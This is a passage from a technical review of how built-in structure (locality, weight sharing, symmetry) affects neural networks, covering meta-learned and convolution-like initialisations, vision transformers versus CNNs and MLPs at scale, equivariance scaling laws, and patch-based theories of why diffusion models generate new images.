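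In one task, networks had to distinguish 20 handwritten characters after seeing five examples of each. The test characters came from alphabets that meta-training had not included. The last column shows what happened when meta-training used only ancient alphabets. (An LSTM is a network that reads its input as a sequence.)

| Architecture | Random start | Meta-learned start | Meta-learned, ancient alphabets only |
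|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| CNN | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |

The fully connected network did slightly better from a meta-learned start than the CNN did from a random one. When both had meta-learned starts, the CNN led by 19.6 points, down from 45.1 when both had random starts. But the fully connected network then made 4.8 times as many errors as the CNN, up from 2.7 times. The transformer came much closer to the CNN by both measures, but it lost 34 points when meta-training covered only ancient alphabets, while the CNN lost 5. Built-in structure was therefore more reliable when the meta-training tasks were less representative.

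In another task, the networks saw noisy examples and had to infer the remainder after division by an unknown number. After meta-training on odd divisors, all four architectures did well on even ones. With images as input and 20 examples, the transformer had the largest mean squared error of the meta-trained networks, 2.5. Networks that started from random weights had errors between 8.8 and 35.4 after ten steps.

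But every architecture failed when meta-training used divisors up to 20 and the test used 21 to 40. The errors ranged from 62 to 89, and each was higher than the same architecture's error from random starting weights. Starting weights that encode the wrong expectation can thus be worse than random ones. The meta-learned LSTM, for example, tended to produce curves like those for the smaller divisors, even when the examples clearly contradicted them.

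Meta-SGD learns both a starting point and $\alpha$, which gives every weight its own step size and direction. A connection whose weight and step size are both zero is in effect deleted, so the method could imitate locality. It cannot fully imitate sharing, because each weight still moves according to its own gradient.

### Convolution-like starts for vision transformers

Designers can also write convolutional structure into the starting weights themselves. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and its attention layers compute weighted averages over all of them. The weights of these averages form an attention map,

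$$M=\mathrm{softmax}(XQK^\top X^\top),$$

where each row of $X$ describes a patch, $Q$ and $K$ are learned matrices, and the softmax makes each row of $M$ positive with a sum of 1.

Zheng, Li and Lucey (2024), in *Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers*, chose the starting $Q$ and $K$ so that each map approximately copies values from a fixed offset, such as one patch to the left. Such a map is a convolution whose filter contains a single 1. An attention layer has several maps, called heads, which can use different offsets, and later channel mixing can combine them, as in Gavrikov and Keuper's networks with random filters. Since there is no image to supply $X$ before training, they used the codes for each patch's position in place of $X$. Finding suitable matrices took about five seconds and required no training images.

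Convolution-like starting weights, with the better of two filter sizes, raised a small transformer's accuracy from 88.63% to 91.62% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.50% to 70.46% on CIFAR-100. The gain on ImageNet was smaller, from 73.42% to 74.40%. In a separate CIFAR-10 comparison at equal depth and width, the best transformers scored 87.30% with standard starting weights and 90.67% with convolution-like ones, while a CNN called ConvMixer with 3×3 filters scored 91.76%. On this small dataset, convolution-like starting weights therefore closed most of the gap to the CNN without permanently constraining the transformer.

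*Structured Initialization for Vision Transformers* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the method, calculates the starting matrices more simply and also reports gains on several other small and medium-sized datasets. Starting weights that aren't based on convolution can help too. *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (2023) imitates patterns found in pretrained transformers and reports gains of 2.5 to 6 points on CIFAR-10. In the 2024 comparison, this method came within half a point of the convolution-like start on that dataset.

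*Making Transformers Logical* (2026) points out that the convolutional pattern exists only implicitly, in the product of $Q$ and $K$, so training may not preserve it. The method is meant to allow this, so that a transformer with enough data can move away from the pattern when it no longer helps.

### How long networks keep their starting point

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how much the starting weights still matter after training. They multiplied the random starting weights of a nine-layer ResNet by factors from 0.1 to 2.5 and trained it on CIFAR-10. With SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although every version fitted at least 99.5% of the training images. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 barely changed the difference.

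With Adam, the difference between the best and worst scales was only 4.3 points. With standard, well-tuned SGD (a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation), the difference was 0.0 points and accuracy reached 94.2%. The number of epochs is therefore a poor guide to how much a network's initialisation still affects it.

Das and colleagues propose three better measures, each summed over the training steps $t$:

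$$\frac1b\sum_t\eta_t^2\ \text{(plain SGD)},\qquad \lambda\sum_t\eta_t\ \text{(weight decay)},\qquad \sum_t\eta_t\ \text{(Adam)},$$

where $b$ is the batch size and $\lambda$ now stands for the strength of weight decay. The measure for weight decay is the easiest to interpret. Each step multiplies a weight by about $1-\eta\lambda$, so without other influences a fraction $e^{-\lambda\sum\eta}$ of the starting value remains. In one setting the sum was 0.94, which leaves 39%, and the starting scale still changed accuracy by 17.4 points. With stronger decay the sum was 4.7, which leaves 1%, and the difference fell below one point.

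These measures help explain why the converted networks of d'Ascoli and colleagues stayed so close to a convolution. The team trained them with plain SGD and no weight decay, using settings that give about 0.008 on the first measure. Das and colleagues still found a difference of about 26 points at 0.012.

However, their experiments varied only the size of the starting weights, and a convolutional arrangement may last longer than a particular size. Weight decay shrinks all the weights in a layer by the same proportion, so on its own it leaves zeros at zero and equal weights equal. Results with Adam also suggest that the arrangement can last. The converted networks still beat an ordinary FCN when d'Ascoli and colleagues trained with Adam, and the vision transformers with convolution-like starts kept their advantage through 200 epochs with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.

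## Replacing built-in structure with more data

Convolution-like starting weights raised a vision transformer's accuracy by 3 points on CIFAR-10 but by only 1 point on ImageNet, which has about 25 times as many training images. Many researchers expect this trend to continue until architecture hardly matters, because a network with enough data can learn whatever its designers could have built in. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is the standard reference for this view, and vision transformers are the standard example in image recognition. But vision transformers still share weights across the whole image, so while their success is evidence that networks can do without locality, it isn't evidence that they can do without weight sharing.

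### What a vision transformer keeps

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the vision transformer (ViT) by applying a language model's architecture to images with as few changes as possible. A 224×224 colour image gives 196 patches of 16×16 pixels, so each patch is a list $x_p$ of 768 numbers. The first layer computes

$$z_p=Ex_p+u_p.$$

The same learned matrix $E$ is applied to every patch, so this step is a convolution whose 16×16 filters move 16 pixels at a time. Each position has its own learned embedding $u_p$, and before training these embeddings contain no information about which patches are neighbours.

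The patch vectors then pass through a series of blocks. In each block, an attention layer adds a weighted average over all patches to each patch's vector, and a small fully connected network then processes each vector separately. The attention layer's learned matrices and the small network's weights are the same for all patches. The base-size ViT has 86 million parameters, but would need about 17 billion if it had separate weights at each of the 196 positions.

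A vision transformer has little built-in locality, because its first attention layer can already combine patches from opposite corners of the image. Without position embeddings, reordering the patches would only reorder the outputs, which is a stronger symmetry than a convolution has. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (Nguyen, Assran and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing the position embeddings lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 82.8% to 81.2%.

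| Network | Locality | Weight sharing |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | in every layer | yes |
| Vision transformer | only within patches | yes |
| Transformer on single pixels | no | yes |
| Multilayer perceptron (a plain fully connected network) | no | no |

### The crossover between CNNs and transformers

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained ViTs on three datasets of increasing size, then fine-tuned them (trained them a little further) on ImageNet. The table compares their ImageNet accuracy with that of a very wide ResNet-152 that Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) pretrained on the same three datasets in *Big Transfer (BiT)*. One of the datasets, JFT-300M, is a private Google collection.

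| Network | Parameters | ImageNet (1.3 million images) | ImageNet-21k (14 million) | JFT-300M (300 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT ResNet (CNN) | 928 million | 81.30% | 85.39% | 87.54% |
| ViT-Base | 86 million | 77.91% | 83.97% | 84.15% |
| ViT-Large | 307 million | 76.53% | 85.15% | 87.12% |
| ViT-Huge | 632 million | – | 85.13% | 88.04% |

With the smallest dataset, the CNN led the best ViT by 3.4 points. With 14 million images they were almost level, and with 300 million the largest ViT was ahead. The ViTs were at a slight disadvantage in this comparison because they were fine-tuned on smaller images than the CNN. With larger images and averaged weights, ViT-Large reached 87.76% and ViT-Huge reached 88.55%, 1 point ahead of the CNN.

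The three datasets also have different labels. For a cleaner test, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of JFT-300M and fitted a linear readout to each network's features. A ResNet-50 did much better than a ViT of similar speed with 9 million images, but the ViT did better with 90 million or more. A larger ResNet and ViT showed the same reversal. The ViTs overfitted more on the small subsets, and the researchers added no regularisation to prevent this, so a carefully tuned ViT might have needed less data to catch up.

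The difference in compute was larger than the difference in accuracy. Pretraining on JFT-300M took 9,900 core-days for the BiT ResNet and 680 for ViT-Large, though the two training procedures also differed. In a more controlled comparison, ViTs needed a quarter to half as much compute as ResNets to reach the same accuracy. A small ViT with convolutional layers in front reached 84.90% accuracy with 106 exaFLOPs of pretraining (one exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations), while a plain ViT with twice that compute reached 84.15%. The largest hybrid and a plain ViT with similar compute both reached 87.12%.

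Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". However, their ViTs learned some of the locality that the architecture lacked. After training, neighbouring patches had similar position embeddings, and some attention maps in the lower layers averaged mainly over nearby patches. Small fully connected networks can similarly develop local filters from suitable data.

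### Treating every pixel as a patch

Nguyen and colleagues removed the remaining locality by giving a transformer single pixels instead of patches. Their model comes close to weight sharing without locality, a combination Neyshabur's experiments did not include, although it uses attention instead of image-sized filters. Reordering the pixels the same way in every image makes no difference to such a network, because its position embeddings start out random and training can fit them to any order.

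The pixel version was more accurate than an otherwise identical ViT with 2×2 patches. Accuracy rose from 83.7% to 86.4% for a small network on CIFAR-100, and from 75.6% to 76.9% for a large network on ImageNet photographs at much reduced resolution. Locality is therefore not necessary for good accuracy, even with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100.

However, the gain may not come from removing locality. A 32×32 image has 256 patches of 2×2 pixels but 1,024 single pixels, so attention compares 16 times as many pairs. When Nguyen and colleagues held the number of patches constant by shrinking the images along with the patches, the pixel version performed worst. Treating each pixel as a patch is also impractical for ordinary photographs, because at 224×224 pixels attention would compare 65,536 times as many pairs as with 16×16 patches.

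In another experiment, they applied one fixed reordering to the pixels of every image before cutting the images into 16×16 patches. After 10,000 random swaps, which moved about 40% of the pixels, ImageNet accuracy fell by 2.3 points. After 25,000 swaps, which moved almost all of them, it fell from 82.8% to 57.6%. Each weight in $E$ applies to the same place within every patch, so a filter can normally detect an edge in any of them. After the reordering, each patch contains a different arrangement of scattered pixels, so the shared weights no longer detect the same thing everywhere. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this explains the large drop and that appropriate weight sharing still matters, especially once locality is gone. They did not test a transformer with separate weights at each position.

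### Multilayer perceptrons at scale

Training a plain multilayer perceptron (MLP) on images directly tests whether data can replace weight sharing as well as locality. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) trained MLPs with modern methods on 64×64-pixel images, and pretrained some on about 12 million images from ImageNet-21k. They augmented the data by randomly cropping and flipping images and by blending pairs of them.

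| Network | Pretraining | Augmentation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 6 blocks | no | no | 58.1% | 30.5% | 8.7% |
| MLP, 6 blocks | no | yes | 75.4% | 50.4% | 31.7% |
| MLP, 6 blocks | yes | no | 69.9% | 43.0% | 15.2% |
| MLP, 6 blocks | yes | yes | 91.5% | 76.4% | 38.7% |
| MLP, 12 blocks | yes | yes | 94.2% | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| MLP, 12 blocks, averaged over 100 crops per test image | yes | yes | 95.5% | 82.6% | 51.5% |
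| ResNet-18 (CNN) | no | yes | 93.2% | 75.6% | 69.7% |

With pretraining, an MLP overtakes a small CNN on CIFAR-10. But the CNN trained on only 50,000 images, and the MLP had 240 times as many for pretraining alone. On ImageNet, the best MLP remains 18 points behind. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that scale can compensate for a lack of inductive bias. Their results support this for the small datasets, when the CNN has no pretraining. With pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the BiT ResNet reached 98.91% on CIFAR-10 and 85.39% on ImageNet, so the MLP still made about four times as many errors on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on ImageNet. (The ResNet was also much larger and used images of higher resolution.)

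Augmentation accounts for much of the MLP's success. On all three datasets, an MLP pretrained on 12 million images without augmentation did worse than one trained with augmentation but not pretrained. Random crops show the same object in different places, which gives the MLP some of the information that a CNN gets from weight sharing. Bachmann and colleagues found that augmentation also made the learned features more local. Averaging over 100 crops of each test image added 8 points on ImageNet, where objects are often off-centre, but only about 1 point on CIFAR-10. So even after pretraining, the MLP had not fully learned to recognise an object wherever it appears.

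An MLP also needs a different division of resources. For a fixed number of passes through the data, the best number of parameters $P$ and of training examples $N$ grew with compute $C$ roughly as

$$P\propto C^{0.35},\qquad N\propto C^{0.65}.$$

With a hundred times the compute, the best MLP has about 5 times as many parameters and trains on about 20 times as many examples. In language transformers, both should grow about tenfold. Bachmann and colleagues attribute the MLP's greater need for examples to its weak inductive bias, but the MLPs classify images, so the two cases differ in task as well as architecture.

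### CNNs with the same budget

The ResNets that transformers overtook were a 2015 design. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) updated many details of the CNN. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, was purely convolutional and competed well with the leading vision transformers of the time.

In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) pretrained NFNets, another modern family of CNNs, on about 4 billion labelled images. The table compares their largest network with ViTs that other groups had pretrained on a similar collection of 3 billion images. Smith and colleagues estimated the ViTs' training time on the same type of chip.

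| Network | Pretraining time (core-hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ (CNN) | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | 280,000 | 90.45% |

With more augmentation during fine-tuning, the CNN reached 90.4%. Its design suits this type of chip particularly well, so it might compare less favourably on other hardware. Even so, these results contradict the idea that convolutional structure becomes a handicap once data are plentiful. Smith and colleagues conclude, like Sutton, that compute and data matter most for any sensibly designed network. But all the networks in their table share weights across positions, so the result does not extend to MLPs.

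By 2026, the kind of pretraining often mattered more than the choice between CNNs and transformers. The *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026) compared networks that label every pixel of outdoor scenes. A DINOv3 transformer with 840 million parameters, pretrained without labels, scored 74.68%. SwinV2-Giant, a transformer with 3 billion parameters and supervised pretraining, scored 66.05%. A ConvNeXt, which is a CNN, scored 68.64% after learning to fill in hidden parts of images and 70.40% after learning to imitate a DINOv3 model, although its fine-tuning had not finished. The DINOv3 transformer and this ConvNeXt also differed in pretraining and fine-tuning, so the gap between their scores can't be attributed to architecture alone.

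### A constant saving or a better exponent

Whether enough data makes structure irrelevant depends on how the error falls as the training set grows. Suppose the error is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$ for $n$ training examples. If a structure makes each example as useful as $k$ examples without it, as weight sharing did in the kernel theory, removing the structure multiplies the error by $k^\alpha$ for every $n$. More data shrinks the difference in percentage points but not this ratio. If the structure increases $\alpha$, the ratio grows with more data.

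Benchmarks can hide a constant ratio because some errors can't be removed. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, contain several objects but have only one label. On a corrected set of labels, the BiT ResNet and ViT-Large both scored 90.54%. Two networks can score nearly the same on such a benchmark even if one learned from far fewer examples.

Physical simulations are a better place to measure the ratio, because the correct answers are exact and researchers can generate as many examples as they like. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained transformers to predict how colliding rigid objects move. The laws of motion stay the same when the whole scene turns, shifts or is mirrored. One transformer was equivariant to all these changes by design. It also used each parameter in about ten times as many operations as the ordinary transformer, because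 it shared more weights. For training compute $C$ between $10^{16}$ and $10^{19}$ operations, the lowest achievable losses fitted

$$L_{\text{ordinary}}=\frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}},\qquad L_{\text{equivariant}}=\frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}.$$

The equivariant network's loss was about half the ordinary transformer's throughout. The ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its loss, since $2^{1/0.268}\approx13$. If the fitted curves were exact, they would meet near $10^{27}$ operations. But the confidence intervals of their exponents overlap, so the gap might equally stay constant or grow.

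The equivariant network's lead was much larger with little data, but augmentation with random rotations and shifts closed that gap when training ran for thousands of passes. In a single pass through abundant data, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network still led at equal compute, so built-in symmetry saved computation instead of data. The saving may be smaller in practice, because ordinary transformers run more efficiently on current hardware. In these experiments, training times could differ tenfold between networks with the same nominal number of operations.

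Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, also found that built-in symmetry improved the exponent. They trained networks to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms, using up to 34 million examples, each only once. The more symmetry an architecture had built in, the faster its loss fell with compute, measured in either operations or hours of training. Adding a loss term that penalised violations of the symmetry did not give an unconstrained network the same benefit.

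The two studies used different kinds of unconstrained network, which may explain part of the disagreement. Brehmer and colleagues compared two transformers of similar design. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found large transformers unstable on their task and instead used a network that passes messages between atoms, which got worse with added depth. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's networks therefore differ in more than symmetry. They also let one equivariant architecture represent finer angular detail, and its exponent improved. This comparison is cleaner, but it shows the value of richer geometric features in a network that already has the symmetry.

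The studies also disagree about how to divide additional compute between training data and parameters. Brehmer and colleagues' ordinary transformer, like the MLPs, did best when most of it went into data, while their equivariant transformer did best with more parameters. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that data and parameters should grow together in all their architectures. A weaker inductive bias therefore does not always mean that more of the compute should go into data.

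*Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models* (2025) also reports a steeper curve for an equivariant network than for a transformer. With 100,000 training examples, the loss fell in proportion to $P^{-0.383}$ for the equivariant network and $P^{-0.120}$ for the transformer, where $P$ is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters reduced the equivariant network's loss by 59% and the transformer's by 24%. Because the amount of data was fixed, these exponents measure how much extra parameters helped each network, not how much data the symmetry saved.

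A theoretical argument suggests when symmetry should improve the exponent. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, start from a bound in which the error falls as $N^{-\gamma s/d}$. Here $N$ is the effective number of parameters, $s$ the smoothness of the target, $\gamma$ a measure of how well the network reuses its parameters, and $d$ the number of dimensions of the input. The positions of $a$ atoms have $d=3a$ dimensions. Moving or turning the whole molecule changes six of them without changing its energy, so a network with this symmetry built in has only $d-6$ dimensions to learn. The exponent rises by a factor of

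$$\frac{d}{d-6},$$

which is 1.25 for 10 atoms but only 1.02 for 100.

By the same reasoning, horizontal and vertical shifts remove at most two dimensions from an image. Weight sharing in a CNN should then mainly reduce the data needed by a constant factor, as it did in Mori and Weber's model and in the kernel theory. Locality improved the exponent in the kernel theory, yet transformers caught up with CNNs without most of that built-in locality. This is probably because a fixed kernel cannot learn which inputs to ignore, whereas attention can learn to concentrate on nearby patches.

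### What additional data cannot supply

Augmentation can replace a symmetry only if it includes the relevant transformations. Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks*, cite a result that infinite ensembles of networks become exactly equivariant when trained with full augmentation. In small experiments with finite networks, *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) found that augmentation with all rotations closed the gap in task performance but never made the networks exactly equivariant. If the training data cover only some orientations, nothing in a plain MLP's architecture extends the pattern to the others. Language models have a similar problem with length. When Teney and colleagues trained a standard transformer to copy sequences of up to 10 symbols, it failed completely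 on much longer ones.

Comparisons between augmentation and built-in symmetry should also give both networks equal computation at test time. An equivariant network in effect evaluates many transformed versions of its input. Averaging an ordinary network's outputs over transformed inputs does the same, as Bachmann and colleagues did with 100 crops. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) concludes that the advantage of built-in symmetry over augmentation depends on a difference in test-time computation.

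Researchers who model atoms still disagree about whether to build symmetry into their models. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) notes that the leading models of forces between atoms mostly have built-in symmetry, while AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, does not. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that models without built-in symmetry, trained on large and varied datasets, match the accuracy of the best models that have it.

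CNNs remain a common choice where data are scarce. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) summarises earlier work in which CNNs did better than ViTs when both had little or no pretraining. In factory inspection, where networks look for small defects in repetitive textures, *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) describes CNNs as a strong and widely used baseline, and gives locality and translation equivariance as reasons. In some fields, researchers cannot gather enough data. Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *The FIL Hypothesis*, calculate that a million hour-long tests, run one after another, would take 114 years.

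## How locality and sharing let image generators make new images

A classifier can fit its training data perfectly with little harm, but an image generator that did so could only copy its training images. It can make new images only if something limits what it learns. According to one theory, the locality and weight sharing of CNNs provide that limit. The theory predicts the output of some trained generators almost pixel by pixel. Its critics agree that the generators work locally, but attribute this to the training photographs rather than the architecture.

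### Why a perfect denoiser copies

Many image generators are diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise. In training, each image $x_0$ is mixed with normally distributed noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\varepsilon.$$

The image is almost clean when $\alpha$ is close to 1 and almost pure noise when $\alpha$ is close to 0. The network receives $x$ and the noise level, and training reduces the squared error of its estimate of $x_0$. To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise and lowers the noise level in small steps. At each step the network estimates the clean image, and the program moves the current image part of the way towards that estimate.

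For a finite training set $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the denoiser with the lowest possible training error has a simple formula:

$$f(x)=\sum_i w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_i\rVert^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

It averages the training images, giving more weight to those that resemble $x$. Suppose the squared distances to two training images are 10 and 12. When the noise variance $1-\alpha$ is close to 1, the nearer image has about 2.7 times the weight of the other, but at a noise variance of 0.1 it has about 22,000 times the weight. Each step towards an image also raises that image's weight. The process therefore ends at a copy of one training image.

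### The best denoiser that is local and shared

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, worked out the best denoiser that has both locality and weight sharing. If $x_{\Omega_q}$ is the patch of the noisy image around pixel $q$, the solution is

$$f_q(x)=\sum_{p\in P}w_p\,p_0,\qquad w_p\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_{\Omega_q}-\sqrt{\alpha}\,p\rVert^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\right),$$

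where $P$ contains every patch of that size from every training image, and $p_0$ is the central pixel of patch $p$. The formula has no learned weights, only training images. It looks like the ideal denoiser, except that each pixel now has its own set of weights, so distant parts of the picture can move towards different training images. Kamb and Ganguli proved that if the process settles down, every pixel equals the centre of the training patch that its surroundings resemble most. They call the result a patch mosaic.

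Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. Here is a smaller, invented version with six pixels in a ring, where each patch is a pixel and its two neighbours. With black as −1 and white as 1, the formulas reduce to

$$f_q(x)=\tanh\left(\frac{\sqrt{\alpha}\,S_q}{1-\alpha}\right),$$

where $S_q$ is the sum of the noisy values in the patch. For the ideal denoiser, the sum covers all six pixels. At $\alpha=0.9$, one step gives:

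| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy value | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Sum over the patch | 1.6 | 1.1 | −0.6 | −1.5 | −1.0 | 0.7 |
| Ideal denoiser | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Local denoiser | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The ideal denoiser is moving toward the all-white training image. The local denoiser produces three white and three black pixels, a pattern that is not in the training set. The local denoiser can end in any pattern in which each pixel matches at least one neighbour. A ring of six pixels has 20 such patterns, and a ring of 32 has 4,870,846.

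Sharing changes nothing in this example, because the training patches look the same at every position. In general, with sharing but no locality, the best denoiser can only produce shifted copies of the training images. With locality but no sharing, it can combine patches from different images, but each patch stays in its original position, so a single training image is returned unchanged. With both restrictions, any training patch can appear at any position, so even a single training image can produce new ones.

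### Predicting what trained networks generate

Kamb and Ganguli trained two small CNNs, a ResNet and a U-Net, as diffusion models on each of four datasets. A U-Net shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again. They gave each network and the formulas the same starting noise and compared the resulting images by $r^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match. The table gives medians over 100 images. "Local" means locality without sharing.

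| Dataset | Network | Ideal | Local | Local and shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ResNet | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| MNIST | U-Net | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ResNet | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Fashion-MNIST | U-Net | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | U-Net | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| CelebA (faces) | ResNet | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| CelebA (faces) | U-Net | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
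| MNIST, circular padding | ResNet | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10, circular padding | ResNet | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | U-Net with attention | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

In the ordinary ResNets, locality accounts for most of the improvement over the ideal denoiser, and sharing adds between 0.05 and 0.12. Sharing matters more with circular padding, in which filters at one edge read pixels from the opposite edge. Most CNNs instead pad the image with zeros, which nearby units can use to detect the border. The formula allows for this by comparing patches at a border only with training patches in the same position relative to it. Like Neyshabur's comparison of classifiers, the table omits one combination, in this case sharing without locality.

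The formula without sharing predicts the U-Net's outputs better on faces, even though the network shares its weights. Each output of this U-Net can depend on the whole image, so the network can use the border to determine position, which is informative in centred portraits. Each ResNet output depends on at most a 17×17 patch of the 32×32 image, and the ResNet's faces were less well formed.

The theory also explains familiar defects such as trousers with three legs, which both the networks and the formula produced. In the last part of the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so parts of a garment that are further apart develop independently.

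The match is much weaker for networks with attention layers, because these layers are not local. A pretrained U-Net with attention scored 0.77 against the formula, whether or not the formula included sharing. The network often produced a recognisable object where the formula gave a similar but incoherent mosaic, as if the network had cut out the object and smoothed the background. Some of its images bore little visible resemblance to the prediction. The theory does not explain how attention produces these differences.

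The theory does not predict the patch size either. At each noise level, Kamb and Ganguli chose the size that best matched the trained network. The size started large and shrank to 3×3. The high scores are therefore good evidence that these networks denoise locally, but weaker evidence about why they do.

### The case for the data

*Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the locality comes from correlations between pixels. The paper points out that transformers also generate new images, although their attention layers have no built-in locality.

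Their argument starts from the best linear denoiser, the Wiener filter. It splits an image into the dataset's principal components, which are uncorrelated patterns of variation. If component $i$ has variance $\lambda_i^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the filter keeps a fraction

$$\frac{\lambda_i^2}{\lambda_i^2+\sigma^2}$$

of that component (leaving out an overall scale). An invented case with two pixels shows how locality can follow. Let each pixel have variance 1 and let their correlation be 0.9. The components are then the pixels' sum and difference, with variances 1.9 and 0.1. At $\sigma^2=1$ the filter keeps 66% of the sum and 9% of the difference, so its estimate of a pixel gives weight 0.37 to that pixel and 0.28 to the other. At $\sigma^2=0.01$ the weights are 0.95 and 0.04. The filter relies on the neighbour when noise is high and almost ignores it when noise is low, which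 is the shrinking patch that Kamb and Ganguli had to measure.

Lukoianov and colleagues then measured how strongly one output pixel of a trained network responds to each input pixel. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer had similar response patterns, and both resembled the Wiener filter's. On centred portraits, the patterns were not local. They varied between output pixels and followed correlations between distant features such as the two eyes.

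In their most direct test, they kept the architecture and changed the data by adding a faint W to every CIFAR-10 image. The W was always in the same place but its colour was random, so all its pixels varied together. A U-Net trained from scratch on these images developed a W-shaped pattern of response at low noise levels. Its convolutions therefore did not prevent it from using distant pixels when those pixels were informative.

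They also compared several formulas with a trained U-Net without attention. Their own formula keeps Kamb and Ganguli's weighted average but replaces the square patch with the pixels that matter most to the Wiener filter, chosen separately for each output pixel. The comparison also included a patch method from Niedoba and colleagues' *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* and a second U-Net that differed only in its starting weights.

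| Predictor | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ (faces) | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser | −0.549 | 0.400 | 0.187 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.303 | 0.795 | 0.283 |
| Niedoba and colleagues | 0.523 | 0.733 | 0.301 |
| Wiener filter | 0.408 | 0.818 | 0.469 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.589 | 0.902 | 0.491 |
| Second U-Net | 0.852 | 0.981 | 0.969 |

A linear filter beats the local shared denoiser on all three datasets, and the new formula beats both. Letting patches move to other positions, as weight sharing would, does not improve the new formula. But on CIFAR-10 and MNIST all the formulas are far from matching the second U-Net, so much of what these networks do remains unexplained.

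Kamb and Ganguli's formula scores 0.303 on CIFAR-10 here, against 0.90 for the U-Net in their own test. The scores may not be on the same scale. A negative $r^2$ is possible only if the measure penalises errors in level and contrast, whereas Kamb and Ganguli describe theirs as a correlation. The studies also used different U-Nets and different numbers of denoising steps. The ranking within each table is therefore more trustworthy than any comparison between the tables.

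In their revised abstract, Lukoianov and colleagues conclude that an architecture's main role is to capture the locality already present in the data. But the data cannot be the whole cause, because the ideal denoiser uses the same training images and is neither local nor able to produce anything new. The Wiener filter avoids copying because it must be linear, which is a restriction on the learner. An explanation based on pixel correlations still has to account for why a large nonlinear network would behave so much like a linear one.

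### The same faces, slightly different networks

Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, ran the opposite experiment to the planted W. They kept the data fixed at 1,000 CelebA portraits, made small changes to a U-Net, and used the same starting noise for every version.

| Change to the U-Net | Generated faces |
|---|---|
| None (three pooling layers) | new and fairly realistic |
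| Four pooling layers | mostly copies of training images |
| Two pooling layers | badly distorted |
| Fewer channels | blurred |
| Circular padding | features no longer tied to their positions |

All five networks had the same pixel correlations to learn from, so the data alone cannot explain the differences. The size of the region that each output depends on cannot explain them either, because it is the same in the standard version as in the versions with fewer channels and with circular padding.

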